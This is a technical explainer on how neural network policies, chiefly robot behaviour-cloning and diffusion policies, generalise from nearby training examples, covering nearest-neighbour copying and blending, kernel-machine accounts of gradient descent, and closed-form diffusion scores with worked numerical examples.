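# How neural network policies generalise from nearby training examples

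## Policies, training examples and distance

A policy is a rule that maps an observation to an action. For a robot arm, the observation is usually one or more camera images together with the arm's position, and the action is a movement of the hand. For a program that plays Go, the observation is the board and the action is a move. A language model is also a policy. Its observation is the text so far, and its action is the next token, which is a word or a fragment of one. Most policies of current interest are neural networks, which are functions with thousands to billions of adjustable numbers that a training process sets from examples. After training, the network must also choose actions for observations that were not among its examples, and doing this is called generalisation. On one simple account, the network in effect finds the most similar training example and repeats its action, or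 blends the actions of several similar examples.

### Training by imitation and by reward

The most direct source of examples is someone who can already do the task. A demonstration is a recorded run of the task, stored as a sequence of observations and the actions taken. Behaviour cloning trains a policy to predict the demonstrator's action from the observation. Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, a textbook, describe the procedure: collect demonstrations, choose a form for the policy, choose a loss (a number that grows with the gap between predicted and demonstrated action), and adjust the policy's parameters to make the loss small. With N recorded pairs of an observation sᵢ and an action aᵢ, and a policy π, training minimises

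L = (1/N) Σᵢ ℓ(π(sᵢ), aᵢ).

The loss ℓ depends on the kind of action. *Reinforcement Learning Agent for a 2D Shooter Game* (2025) gives the usual choices: squared error for continuous actions, such as the movement of a hand, and cross-entropy for actions picked from a fixed list. Cross-entropy penalises a policy for giving low probability to the action the demonstrator chose. The first stage of training a language model has the same form, with existing text as the demonstrations.

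*An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues, 2018) counts ALVINN, a driving system from 1988, among the first successes of imitation learning because it steered a vehicle across North America. Its network had an input layer of 30 by 32 units and a single hidden layer of five units.

Reinforcement learning, or training by reward, needs no demonstrator. The policy acts, the environment returns a score, and training makes the actions that led to higher scores more likely. It combines easily with behaviour cloning. Osa and colleagues note that AlphaGo, the program that beat a human Go master, started from a network trained on human games and then improved through play. The simple account is easier to test with behaviour cloning, because each training observation comes with one demonstrated action. Researchers can write the training set out as a table and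 check whether the network does more than look up actions in it. A record of training by reward also contains the many poor actions the policy tried, and copying from it would reproduce them. Most direct comparisons between networks and tables therefore come from behaviour cloning, and mostly from robots.

Robot policies often predict an action chunk, a short sequence of actions that the robot carries out before the policy takes a new observation. A single stored "action" can therefore be a whole sequence of movements.

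### Copying and blending

A lookup table stores training observations and actions, and a policy retrieves one entry from it unchanged. A nearest-neighbour policy finds the stored observations most similar to the current one and copies or averages their actions.

Suppose a robot has three demonstrations of reaching for a cup. With the cup at 10, 20 and 30 cm, the demonstrated reaches were 12, 22 and 35 cm. The cup is now at 24 cm. Copying the nearest demonstration, at 20 cm, gives a reach of 22 cm. Averaging uses the two nearest demonstrations, at 20 and 30 cm, which are 4 and 6 cm from the cup. Their weights are proportional to 1/4 and 1/6. Scaled to sum to 1, the weights are 0.6 and 0.4, so the reach is 0.6 × 22 + 0.4 × 35 = 27.2 cm.

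Then someone moves the cup to 45 cm. The nearest entry is still the one at 30 cm, so copying gives 35 cm and the hand stops 10 cm short. Averaging does worse because it includes the even shorter reach stored for 20 cm. A third rule extends a straight line through the two nearest entries, and its result shows how widely the rules can differ.

| Rule | Reach for a cup at 24 cm | Reach for a cup at 45 cm |
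|---|---|---|
| Copy the nearest entry | 22 cm | 35 cm |
| Average the two nearest by inverse distance | 27.2 cm | 30.1 cm |
| Continue the line through the two nearest | 27.2 cm | 54.5 cm |

Averaging and the straight line give exactly the same results between stored positions, but past the last one their results differ by 24 cm. We can't tell from the three demonstrations which is right.

Memorisation means reproducing a training action almost exactly. Interpolation means producing an action that lies between those of nearby training examples, such as the 27.2 cm reach in the example above. Extrapolation means acting on an input outside the range of the training examples, such as a cup at 45 cm. When an observation has many components, the range becomes a region, for which researchers often use the convex hull, the smallest shape without dents that contains every training point. An input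 is in distribution if it resembles those that the training process would produce, and out of distribution if it does not. An input can be within the range and still be out of distribution, as with a cup at 24 cm in a nearly dark room when every demonstration took place in daylight. The edge of the training data is the region where stored examples become sparse or stop, which in this example is somewhere past 30 cm.

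Policies also reach that edge when their own small mistakes build up, which is called compounding error. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) describes how a deviation leads to states that the expert rarely or never visited, where the policy is less accurate, so the deviation grows. A low average loss on the demonstrations therefore doesn't guarantee that the robot will complete the task, as the survey *Physical AI* (2026) notes about behaviour cloning in general.

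Real nearest-neighbour policies weight their neighbours in various ways. Pari, Shafiullah and colleagues (2021), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Representation Learning for Visual Imitation*, built one for opening cabinet doors. It takes the k nearest stored images, at distances d₁ to dₖ, and returns

â = Σᵢ exp(−dᵢ) aᵢ / Σᵢ exp(−dᵢ),

so that an example's influence falls off exponentially with its distance. On the cup at 24 cm, with k = 2, this rule gives 23.5 cm if the distances are in centimetres and 27.9 cm if they are in tenths of a metre. The data are the same and only the unit has changed. Inverse-distance weights do not have this sensitivity, but it is an early sign of how much rides on the measure of distance.

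### When the average is wrong

Averaging actions works only if a blend of valid actions is also valid, and Pari and colleagues acknowledge that their policy depends on this assumption. It fails when there is an obstacle. For example, if a robot is driving towards a pillar, and half of the demonstrations turn 30 degrees left while half turn 30 degrees right, the average turn is zero and the robot hits the pillar.

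A network trained on squared error reaches the same result without a table. Write the left turn as −30, the right turn as +30 and the prediction as p. The average loss is ½(p + 30)² + ½(p − 30)² = p² + 900, which is smallest at p = 0, the collision course. Predicting either of the real detours gives an average loss of 1,800, twice as much. In general, squared error is smallest at the mean of the demonstrated actions for each observation. Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use this result in *Learning Navigation from Multimodal Demonstrations with Geometric Candidate Modes* to explain why behaviour cloning fails at navigation.

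Robots fail in this way. *Manipulate by Seeing* (2023) tested a robot arm on pushing a block to a target with an obstacle in between, using 100 demonstrations split equally between left and right. The behaviour-cloned policy failed all 20 trials, pushing the block forward into the obstacle. A controller that used a learned model to choose the candidate action predicted to end nearest to the goal image succeeded in 95% of trials.

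However, demonstrations can disagree without causing the failure. In *ElevateHead*, Yang (2026) varied the obstacle task in simulation and compared a regression policy, which outputs a single predicted action in one pass, with five policies that sample an action from a range of possibilities. When the demonstrations showed two ways round the obstacle, the sampling policies' success rate was on average 72 percentage points higher. The gap vanished when the path midway between the two routes also reached the goal. It mostly closed when a small shift in the starting position indicated which route to take, because the observation then determined the action, leaving nothing to average. Yang did not find the same pattern on the other tasks tested. On one of those, also about avoiding obstacles, a squared-error policy went from never succeeding to always succeeding when it took a new observation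 every two steps instead of every ten.

Policies can collide for reasons other than averaging. In simulated navigation by Peng and colleagues, a plain behaviour-cloned network collided in 80% of trials on new maps, and a diffusion policy collided in 81%. A diffusion policy produces an action by removing noise from a random starting point in several steps, so it can choose one side of an obstacle. It probably collided because it switched sides between predictions. Copying a single stored entry can cause the same problem. It never outputs the average of a left and a right detour, because no demonstration contains it, but the nearest entry may be a left detour at one moment and a right detour at the next.

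### What "near" means

In the cup example, each observation was one number, so the distance between two observations was obvious. A camera image contains many thousands of numbers, and the obvious way to measure the distance between two images, comparing them pixel by pixel, is often a bad one. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Representation Alignment Is Only as Good as the Teacher's Behavioral Structure* that a new texture on the table changes a large share of the pixels but can leave the required grasp unchanged. Moving the block by a few centimetres changes far fewer pixels and can require the gripper to approach from a different position.

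A network turns each input into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents it, and distances between inputs can be measured between their embeddings rather than their raw pixels. The choice of embedding can decide whether a nearest-neighbour policy works at all. Pari and colleagues ran nearest-neighbour policies on the same 71 door-opening demonstrations with two embeddings. With an embedding from a network trained only on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the robot opened the door in none of 30 trials. With one from the same kind of network after further training on images from the demonstrations, without their actions, it succeeded in 80%. The two differed little on held-out recordings, with mean squared errors of 0.098 and 0.092, and the difference became large only when the robot had to act in situations created by its own previous moves.

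*Demystifying Diffusion Policies* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar contrast for a robot that grasps cups. Retrieval by pixel distance succeeded in 63.3% of runs, and retrieval in a learned embedding succeeded in all of them. Both methods picked the correct demonstration every time when given familiar observations, but the pixel search took about ten times as long per decision. Its slowness may account for part of the gap, which makes this comparison harder to interpret than the one with doors.

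Zhang and colleagues measure whether an embedding places states that call for similar actions close together. For each recorded state, they find its ten nearest neighbours from the same task and compare the expert's next 50 steps from that state with those from each neighbour. They divide the average difference by the one expected for randomly chosen states and subtract the result from one. A score of 1 means that neighbours share the same actions, and a score near 0 means that their actions are no more alike than those of random pairs. In one task with an alarm clock, the expert was about to close the gripper. DINOv2, an image network, placed that moment next to two others in which the gripper closed, while DA3, a network for 3D geometry, placed it next to two in which the gripper stayed open. All eleven general-purpose vision networks in the study scored lower than π0.5, a vision-language-action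 model, which is a large robot policy built on a model pretrained on images and text.

There is evidence that training on the task produces this measure of distance. In *Control-oriented Clustering of Visual Latent Representation*, Qi, Yin and Yang (2024) trained image-based policies by behaviour cloning and tracked how the embeddings of the training images changed. In a lunar-landing game with four possible actions, the embeddings formed four clusters, one per action. In another task, a robot pushed a T-shaped block to a target using continuous actions, which offer no ready-made classes. The embeddings clustered by where the target lay relative to the block and which way the block had to turn. Grouping the images by the similarity of their raw action numbers revealed no such clusters, so the trained network seems to have placed images near each other when roughly the same work remained to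 be done. The clustering was weaker with 100 demonstrations than with 500.

Policies trained by reward have no demonstrated actions to compare, so researchers define the closeness of states by their consequences. *PAMD* (2026) sets out the principle that two states are close if they bring similar immediate rewards and lead to similar next states.

The simple account therefore needs a store of examples and a measure of distance to predict anything, and the distance is often measured in a trained network's embedding. A lookup table that searches this embedding already includes part of what the network learned. If a robot ignores a new tablecloth, the generalisation may come from the embedding rather than from the lookup.

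He and colleagues propose a strong form of this account, in which a diffusion policy trained on a small dataset essentially memorises a lookup table. It finds the closest training image in its embedding and recalls the action sequence that goes with it. Counting successful grasps will not always show when such a table predicts what the network does and when it stops doing so. With the cup at 24 cm, reaches of 22 cm and 27.2 cm might both end with the cup in the hand, and only the actions themselves would show whether the network had copied one demonstration or blended several. A cup at 45 cm gives a sharper test, because no copy or weighted average of the three demonstrations can exceed 35 cm. If the network reaches 50 cm, it is doing something other than copying or averaging them.

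## Theory of a network's output as a weighted sum over training examples

In *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine*, Domingos (2020) showed that the output of any model trained by gradient descent in small steps is close to a weighted sum over its training examples, with more weight on examples that are more similar to the new input. Domingos concluded that deep networks are equivalent to a method that "simply memorizes the data and uses it directly for prediction". The central calculation is sound and appears to support the simple account for every trained network, but the theorem defines similarity unusually. An example can be similar to the new input by this definition while being far from it in the ordinary sense.

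### How one example changes another prediction

Gradient descent changes a network's parameters in many small steps, each of which lowers the loss a little. Suppose the network's prediction for input x is a single number f(x), such as the length of a reach. The error on training example i is eᵢ = f(xᵢ) − yᵢ, where yᵢ is the demonstrated action, and the loss is ½ Σᵢ eᵢ². The gradient ∇f(x) has one entry per parameter, which is the rate at which f(x) changes as that parameter increases.

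One step changes the parameters w by

Δw = −ε Σᵢ eᵢ ∇f(xᵢ),

where the learning rate ε is a small number that sets the size of the step. Each example's error therefore moves the parameters along that example's own gradient. All inputs share the same parameters, so the prediction at a new input, the query x, moves as well. For a small step, it moves by the dot product of its gradient with the change in the parameters, which means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up:

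Δf(x) ≈ ∇f(x) · Δw = −ε Σᵢ eᵢ K(x, xᵢ), where K(x, xᵢ) = ∇f(x) · ∇f(xᵢ).

K is a kernel, a function that measures how strongly one input's training signal affects the prediction at another. It is large if the same parameters affect both predictions in the same direction. It is zero if the two predictions depend on different parameters, and negative if parameter changes that raise one prediction tend to lower the other.

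The gradients usually change during training, so K changes too. Adding up all the steps, and letting them become infinitely small, gives

f_T(x) = f₀(x) − Σᵢ ∫ eᵢ(t) Kₜ(x, xᵢ) dt,

where f₀ is the prediction before training and f_T the prediction after it. An example contributes a lot if its error stayed large while its gradient overlapped with the query's. The derivation works for any number of layers and any differentiable model.

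This sum need not favour nearby examples, as a model with one parameter shows. Let f(x) = wx. The gradient of f with respect to w is x, so the kernel is K(x, x′) = x × x′. Suppose the training examples are x = 1 with target 2 and x = 3 with target 6. Training starts from w = 0 with a learning rate of 0.01, and the model is then evaluated at x = 1.

| | Example at 1 | Example at 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel with the query at 1 | 1 | 3 |
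| Error before training | −2 | −6 |
| Contribution to the prediction in the first step | 0.02 | 0.18 |
| Contribution over the whole of training | 0.2 | 1.8 |

Per unit of error, the example at 3 counts three times as much as the example at the query. The error at 3 is also three times as large, so that example contributes nine times as much in total. Training ends at w = 2, and 1.8 of the final prediction of 2 comes from the more distant example.

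The sum can also exceed any average of the training outputs. Fitted to the three cup demonstrations at 10, 20 and 30 cm, the same model converges to w = 1.15 and reaches 51.75 cm for a cup at 45 cm, well past the 35 cm limit for copies and averages. The formula still accounts for the full 51.75 cm because its terms are errors multiplied by kernel values, which grow with the query.

### Why the result is not an ordinary kernel machine

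A kernel machine is a model whose prediction is Σᵢ aᵢ K(x, xᵢ) + b. Training sets the coefficients aᵢ and the constant b, and they are then the same for every query. To bring the formula above into this shape, Domingos defines the path kernel as the sum of Kₜ over the whole of training,

K_path(x, xᵢ) = ∫ Kₜ(x, xᵢ) dt,

and multiplies and divides each term by it. The coefficient then becomes

aᵢ = −∫ eᵢ(t) Kₜ(x, xᵢ) dt / ∫ Kₜ(x, xᵢ) dt,

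and b is the starting prediction f₀(x). Apart from the minus sign, aᵢ is the average error on example i during training, with each moment weighted by the kernel at that moment. The main objection to the theorem is that the query x appears in this average, and in b as well.

For instance, suppose training has an early and a late period of equal length, and one example has an error of 4 in the early period and 1 in the late one. Its kernel with query A is 1 early and 3 late, and its kernel with query B is 3 early and 1 late. The path kernel is 4 in both cases, so the example is equally similar to A and B. But its average error, weighted by the kernel, is (4 × 1 + 1 × 3)/4 = 1.75 for A and (4 × 3 + 1 × 1)/4 = 3.25 for B, so it has nearly twice the effect on B as on A.

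The division can also be undefined. If the kernel is 1 early in training and −1 late, the path kernel is zero, although the example has moved the prediction by 4 − 1 = 3 units. A formula whose coefficients may vary freely with the query also places no restriction on the model. Any function g fits it wherever K(x, x₁) isn't zero, if a₁(x) = g(x)/K(x, x₁) and the other coefficients are zero. The theorem contributes the link between the coefficients and the course of training.

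Domingos acknowledges that the coefficients depend on the query, but argues that they play a similar role to those in an ordinary kernel machine. Courtois, Morel and Arias (2022), in *Can neural networks extrapolate?*, find this dependence difficult to interpret and recommend stopping before the division. The earlier formula is easier to interpret because the rate at which the network's output changes at each instant is exactly a kernel machine. The trained network is then the starting network plus the accumulated output of many such machines, each with a slightly different kernel.

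### Very wide networks

The objection is much weaker if the kernel stays constant during training. K then comes outside the integral, and each example's coefficient becomes −∫ eᵢ(t) dt, which doesn't depend on the query. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018) had already proved in *Neural Tangent Kernel* that the kernel becomes constant as the number of units in each hidden layer goes to infinity. They call Kₜ the neural tangent kernel, and Domingos's path kernel is its integral over training time.

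Before training, the kernel of a narrow network depends on the random values of its parameters. *Les Houches Lectures on Deep Learning at Large & Infinite Width* (2023) explains that this randomness averages out as the width grows, by the law of large numbers. The kernel approaches a limit that depends only on the depth of the network, the type of unit and the spread of the starting parameters. It then stays at this limit during training because so many units contribute to fitting the data that the change in each shrinks towards zero, while their combined effect on the output remains large.

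With squared error, a fully trained network of this kind predicts

f(x) = f₀(x) + k(x)ᵀ **K**⁻¹ (y − f₀(X)).

Here k(x) lists the kernel values between the query and each example, **K** is the table of kernel values between all pairs of examples, and y − f₀(X) lists the gaps between the targets and the starting predictions. Multiplying by the inverse of **K** corrects for overlap between examples, so two near-duplicates don't count double, and can make some weights negative. Apart from the starting prediction, this is kernel regression, a standard statistical method.

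Jacot and colleagues compared networks with 500 and 10,000 units per layer. After 200 training steps, the narrower network's kernel had grown noticeably, while the wider network's was almost unchanged. According to the survey *Neural Tangent Kernel* (2022), a constant kernel also requires a change to the usual scaling of the parameters, under which the starting kernel grows without limit as width increases. *An Overview of Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Infinite Neural Networks* (2022) adds that the learning rate must be small enough. It also reports that later work extended the convergence results to convolutional networks, which are commonly used for images.

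Practical networks usually behave differently. *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization* (Guo, He and Morel, 2026) cites earlier experiments in which the best trained networks far outperformed kernels from randomly initialised ones, which suggests that the change in the kernel during training is useful. On easy tasks this change may be unnecessary. *Gradient Kernel Regression* (Calder, 2021) used the kernel of an untrained network in a regression to distinguish handwritten 1s from 7s. The regression was 99% accurate when the network's own predictions were no better than chance, and training the network only raised it to the same accuracy. The kernel also gave its best results before training on photographs of birds and cats, but in that test only the last layers were untrained, and the layers before them had already been trained on a large collection of images.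 Calder also refitted the coefficients each time, so the results show how useful the kernel is but don't test Domingos's theorem.

### Finite steps and practical optimisers

Domingos's proof assumes infinitely small training steps. When steps are finite, the approximation Δf ≈ ∇f · Δw has an error if the gradient changes during the step. Courtois and colleagues show that the total error is at most proportional to the sum of the squared step sizes. The error is zero for f(x) = wx, because the gradient with respect to w is x, which stays the same as w changes.

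Bell, Geyer and colleagues (2023), in *An Exact Kernel Equivalence for Finite Classification Models*, remove the error with the exact path kernel, which averages the query's gradient along the straight line between the parameters before and after each step. For example, let f(x) = w²x, with a query at 1 and a step that moves w from 1 to 1.5. The prediction rises from 1 to 2.25, a change of 1.25. The gradient at the query is 2w, which is 2 at the start of the step, so the usual approximation gives a change of 2 × 0.5 = 1. The average gradient along the step is 2.5, which gives the exact change, 2.5 × 0.5 = 1.25. The training examples keep their gradients from the start of the step, because those gradients determined the step.

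Summing this over all steps gives an exact formula for a finite network. It also partly answers the objection about coefficients, because within each step an example's coefficient is its loss derivative at the start of that step, whatever the query. The result is one kernel machine per training step. Bell and colleagues can merge these machines into a single one only if two conditions hold. The network must give the same output for every input before training, which they arrange by setting the last layer to zero, and the derivative of the loss with respect to the network's output must stay constant during training.

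Cross-entropy meets the second condition if the network's output is defined as the logarithm of each class's probability. The derivative of the loss with respect to the output is then always −1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. The size of the error still affects the result through the kernel, because the gradient of a log-probability shrinks as the network becomes confident in the correct answer. Squared error does not meet the condition, so for a policy that learns continuous movements with squared error, the exact result is a collection of kernel machines, one for each training step.

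Bell and colleagues checked the formula numerically. For a small network that sorted points into three classes, the kernel's predictions matched the network's to within the computer's rounding error. For a network trained on the handwritten digits in MNIST, evaluating the gradient once per training step, as earlier methods did, was not accurate enough, so they averaged 200 evaluations per step to get a close match. The method also requires the parameters from every training step and the gradient of every example at each step, which makes it computationally demanding for large policies.

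Most policies are trained with more elaborate procedures than plain gradient descent. These use mini-batches, which are small random subsets of the examples, and optimisers that adjust each step based on earlier ones. Guo and colleagues extend the formula to four common training procedures.

| Procedure | What changes in the weighted sum | Remaining error at most proportional to |
|---|---|---|
| Stochastic gradient descent | The formula gives the average output over random mini-batches | The learning rate |
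| Momentum | An error keeps affecting later steps, with exponentially fading strength | The learning rate |
| RMSprop | Parameters with large past gradients count less in the kernel | The learning rate |
| Adam | Errors persist as with momentum, and the kernel changes as with RMSprop | The square root of the learning rate |

The choice of optimiser therefore affects which examples count as similar. The guarantee for Adam is weaker than the others. At a learning rate of 0.0001, the square root is 0.01, a hundred times larger, although unknown constants multiply both. The proofs also require smooth networks. Many networks use ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged, and the proofs cover these only between the points where a unit switches on or off. The formulas describe the average over many possible training runs, but a robot uses the network from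 only one run. The experiments examine how training changes the kernel and do not compare the formulas with the networks' actual outputs.

### When nearby examples count most

Nearby examples count most only if the kernel falls as the distance between two inputs grows. Very wide networks have such a kernel if all input vectors have the same length. Jacot and colleagues give a formula that builds the limiting kernel layer by layer, starting from the dot product of the two inputs plus a constant. For inputs of equal length, the dot product depends only on the angle between them. It follows from the formula that the kernel then falls as the angle grows from zero to a right angle, whatever the depth. Jacot and colleagues note that data with many components often have roughly equal lengths. When lengths differ, a long and distant input can outweigh a short and close one in a ReLU network, as it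 can in the linear model f(x) = wx.

A network whose kernel falls with distance still differs from a nearest-neighbour policy far from the data. The policy of Pari and colleagues divides by the sum of its weights, so it returns an average of stored actions at any distance from the data. The formula for wide networks has no such division. If the kernel falls to zero far from every example, the correction vanishes and the prediction returns to f₀(x), the output before training. With the cup at 45 cm, a nearest-neighbour policy would still reach 35 cm, while the output of a network with such a kernel would move back towards its untrained value.

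In networks of ordinary width, training changes the kernel according to the task. When Guo and colleagues trained small networks on a sine wave, nearby inputs ended up with similar gradients. After training on a square wave, which jumps between two values, nearby inputs could have very different gradients if they were close to a jump. Demonstrations can contain such jumps, as in Yang's obstacle task, where a small shift in the starting position indicated the route. The kernel can also link distant inputs. Domingos gives the example of inputs at the peaks of a sine wave, which can have similar gradients however far apart they are.

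The same effect appears in classification. Guo and colleagues trained a network to separate points on a circle of radius 1 from points inside a slightly smaller disc. For several test points, the 100 nearest training points by ordinary distance came from both classes, but the 100 nearest by kernel came increasingly from the test point's own class as training went on. Courtois and colleagues ran a similar experiment and found that the two sets of neighbours largely overlapped. Their disc had a radius of only 0.5, which left a wide gap between the classes, so a point's neighbours by ordinary distance mostly shared its class. On MNIST and on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, Guo and colleagues found that training raised the kernel between images of the same class and moved it towards zero between images of different classes.

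These comparisons use a normalised kernel, which divides K by the lengths of the two gradients. This removes the difference in length that made the example at 3 count more than the example at 1. For f(x) = wx, the normalised kernel is 1 for every pair of positive inputs, however far apart. The experiments therefore show which inputs have gradients that point the same way, but not how much each example contributes to a prediction. Bell and colleagues did not normalise the kernel. They found in their three-class test that kernel values were not proportional to distance, and that in most directions they rose as the query moved away from the training data.

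One part of the kernel, the dot product of two embeddings, is familiar from the previous section. Courtois and colleagues point out that if a network's last layer is linear, the gradient with respect to that layer's weights is the embedding the layer receives. The last layer therefore adds the dot product of the two embeddings to the kernel. For embeddings of equal length, the nearest neighbour has the largest dot product. A lookup table that searches the final embedding uses this part of the kernel but omits the contribution of all earlier layers and the errors that determined how much each example counted.

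### Consequences for policies

The theorem implies that demonstrations in behaviour cloning can affect the action at a new observation only to the extent that the gradients overlap. Guo and colleagues illustrate this with a network of six ReLU units that learned the line y = 2x + 1 from inputs between 0 and 1.98. When one unit switched on only above 2, no training example activated it, so its parameters never changed. Above 2, it added its untrained output to the prediction, and the test error stayed higher than in a network whose units all switched on within the training range. A robot policy could fail in the same way when the cup is further away than in any demonstration.

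If a policy starts from a pretrained model, f₀(x) is that model's output rather than a random network's. When a vision-language-action model is fine-tuned on demonstrations, for example, the sum over demonstrations only corrects what the pretrained model would have done. Pretraining also determines the kernel at the start of fine-tuning, and so influences how much each demonstration affects the output for a given observation. Sensible behaviour far from every demonstration could therefore come from f₀(x), the kernel or both.

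For diffusion policies, the formula applies to the noise the network predicts at each step. Guo and colleagues argue that training examples with noise levels close to that of the current step get the most weight, because the network receives similar codes for similar noise levels. They do not test this in their experiments. The policy feeds the result of each step into the next, so the final action depends on a chain of predictions.

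The theorem is compatible with a policy that copies, blends or extrapolates, so it can't be used to tell which of these a policy does. Courtois and colleagues trained a network to fill in the interior of closed outlines, and its output overlapped the correct shapes by 99.8%. On a more complicated outline, the overlap fell to 51%. Another network, whose structure they had designed for a one-dimensional version of the task, was trained on sequences containing 10 ones and was almost perfect on sequences containing 20. They take the failures as evidence that networks learn only by similarity to known examples. But the weighted sum fits the success equally well, so it can't by itself explain why one network failed and the other did not. The difference must lie in the kernels and errors, which the experiments described here measured for simple curves, small classification tasks and images, but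 not for robot policies.

A demonstration can also have a large term in the sum without being necessary for the policy's output. Removing it changes the course of training, and therefore all the other terms. Influence functions are meant to estimate the effect of such a removal. For f(x) = wx, the example at 3 contributed 1.8 of the final prediction of 2, but training on the example at 1 alone would still have ended at w = 2 and given the same prediction.

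## Theory of when diffusion policies copy stored actions

For a finite set of stored actions, the best possible denoising step has an exact formula, and a diffusion policy that followed it perfectly would always end on a stored action. A trained policy can produce other actions, either because its network only approximates this formula or because the training data don't determine the correct step for an observation that no demonstration contains.

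### Denoising and the score

Training adds noise to the demonstrated actions. A stored action â becomes the noisy action

a = Gâ + σε,

where ε is a random draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, σ is the noise level, and G is a factor that usually shrinks the action as the noise grows. The network receives the noisy action and the noise level, and training with squared error teaches it to predict ε. To choose an action, the policy starts from pure noise and works from high noise levels to low ones, using the network's prediction at each step.

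The predicted noise is closely related to the score, the gradient of log p(a), where p(a) is the probability density of noisy actions at the current noise level. The score points in the direction in which this density increases fastest. With only one stored action, the density is a bell curve centred on Gâ, and the score is (Gâ − a)/σ², which equals −ε/σ. Subtracting the predicted noise therefore moves the noisy action in the direction of the score.

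When there are several stored actions, the same noisy action could have come from any of them. Squared error is smallest at the mean, as in the example of the robot and the pillar, so the best prediction is an average over the possible origins. Mishra and Manchester (2026), in *Training-Free Imitation Learning with Closed-Form Diffusion Policies*, give the resulting score for N stored actions:

∇ log p(a) = (k(a) − a) / σ², with k(a) = Σᵢ wᵢ G âᵢ

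and wᵢ = exp(−‖a − Gâᵢ‖² / 2σ²) / Σⱼ exp(−‖a − Gâⱼ‖² / 2σ²).

The weight wᵢ is the probability that the noisy action a came from the stored action âᵢ. It depends on the distance ‖a − Gâᵢ‖ between the two, measured relative to the noise level. A softmax turns these distances into positive weights that sum to 1. The target k(a) is the weighted average of the stored actions, and the score points from the noisy action towards it. The formula needs only the dataset, so Mishra and Manchester can run a robot on a version of it without training a network.

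### An example with two stored actions

Suppose the stored actions are −1 and +1, the noisy action is 0.2, and there is no rescaling, so G = 1. The noisy action is 0.8 from +1 and 1.2 from −1. At noise level 1, the weights are proportional to exp(−0.8²/2) = 0.73 and exp(−1.2²/2) = 0.49. Scaled to sum to 1, they are 0.60 and 0.40, so the target is 0.60 × 1 + 0.40 × (−1) = 0.20. At lower noise levels, the same distances give +1 a much larger share of the weight.

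| Noise level | Weight on +1 | Target | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.003 |
| 0.5 | 0.83 | 0.66 | 1.9 |
| 0.2 | over 0.999 | 1.00 | 20 |

At noise level 1, the target is almost equal to the noisy action, so the score is close to zero. At noise level 0.2, the target is almost +1 and the pull towards it is strong.

For these two actions, the target simplifies to tanh(a/σ²), an S-shaped function that rises from −1 to +1. At noise levels of 1 and above, the target is always closer to zero than the noisy action is, so the policy moves the action towards the average of the two stored actions. Below 1, the target for a noisy action near zero is further from zero than the action is, so the policy moves the action away from the average. As the action approaches +1, the weight on +1 rises, which brings the target closer to +1. *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion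 models* (Kamb and Ganguli, 2024) describes this as positive feedback that quickly concentrates nearly all the weight on a single stored point.

A diffusion policy therefore also does the averaging that sends a regression policy into the pillar, but only while the noise is high. Denoising with the exact score undoes the added noise, so a network that learned the score perfectly would output only stored actions, with the same distribution as the stored data. In this example, half of all runs would end at −1 and half at +1.

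### Adding the observation

A policy must also take the observation into account. Mishra and Manchester do this by adding a second distance to the weights, between the embedding z of the current observation and the embedding ẑᵢ of each stored one:

wᵢ ∝ exp(−‖a − Gâᵢ‖² / 2σ² − ‖z − ẑᵢ‖² / 2h²).

The bandwidth h sets how near a stored observation must be for its action to count. At the start of denoising, the noise is so high that the first term is nearly the same for every stored action, and the observations determine the weights. With a bandwidth of 5 cm, the three cup demonstrations from the first section start with these weights:

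| Demonstration | Weight with the cup at 24 cm | Weight with the cup at 45 cm |
|---|---|---|
| Cup at 10 cm, reach of 12 cm | 1.6% | under 0.01% |
| Cup at 20 cm, reach of 22 cm | 58.9% | 0.03% |
| Cup at 30 cm, reach of 35 cm | 39.5% | 99.97% |

With the cup at 24 cm, the first target is the weighted average, 27.0 cm. But as the noise falls, the weights again concentrate on one action, so the policy ends at 12, 22 or 35 cm, with the probabilities in the table. A larger bandwidth only increases the number of actions the policy can end at, without blending them.

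With the cup at 45 cm, every demonstration is further away than with the cup at 24 cm, yet the policy is almost certain to copy the nearest one. The ratio of the nearest observation's weight to the second-nearest's is exp((d₂² − d₁²)/2h²), where d₁ and d₂ are the distances to those two observations. The difference d₂² − d₁² is 36 − 16 = 20 for the cup at 24 cm and 625 − 225 = 400 for the cup at 45 cm. The weights depend on how much closer one demonstration is than the next, not on whether any is close. Past the edge of the data, this policy therefore copies the last demonstration more and more consistently as the cup moves away.

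The same happens in gaps inside the data if they are wide compared with the bandwidth. With the cup at 24 cm and a bandwidth of 1 cm, the demonstration at 20 cm has over 99.99% of the weight. Mishra and Manchester note that the nearest example dominates in sparse regions, whereas several similar examples share the weight in dense ones. Raw images pose a different problem because points with very many components tend to be almost equally far apart, so no neighbour stands out.

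### Blending despite a perfect fit

The formula assumes a bandwidth, which the training loss doesn't determine. When observations are continuous, almost every one occurs only once in the demonstrations, with a single action, so the loss is lowest if the network returns that action. The loss has no term for a cup at 24 cm, because no demonstration contains one. A network that minimises the loss perfectly must therefore copy the stored actions at the demonstrated observations, but it could return any action between them.

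In *Is Your Conditional Diffusion Model Actually Denoising?*, Pfrommer, Dou and colleagues (2025) instead assume that the network fits the training data exactly and that, of all the functions that do so, it learns the one that varies most smoothly with the observation. They prove that, under this assumption and when the observation is a single number, the denoising direction at a new observation is a weighted sum of the directions at the stored ones, with weights that depend only on the observation. With two stored observations, the weights change linearly with the observation.

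Take only the cup demonstrations at 20 and 30 cm, again without rescaling. For a single stored reach, the score is (â − a)/σ². With the cup at 24 cm, the weights are 0.6 and 0.4, so the combined score is

0.6 (22 − a)/σ² + 0.4 (35 − a)/σ² = (27.2 − a)/σ².

This equals the score for a single stored reach of 27.2 cm, so the policy ends at that reach, which no demonstration contains. With the cup at 45 cm, the linear weights are −1.5 and 2.5, which gives a reach of 54.5 cm. This kind of smoothness reproduces the straight-line rule from the first section, while the kernel with a bandwidth reproduces copying. Both fit the demonstrations perfectly, so a low training error can't show that a diffusion policy copies at new observations.

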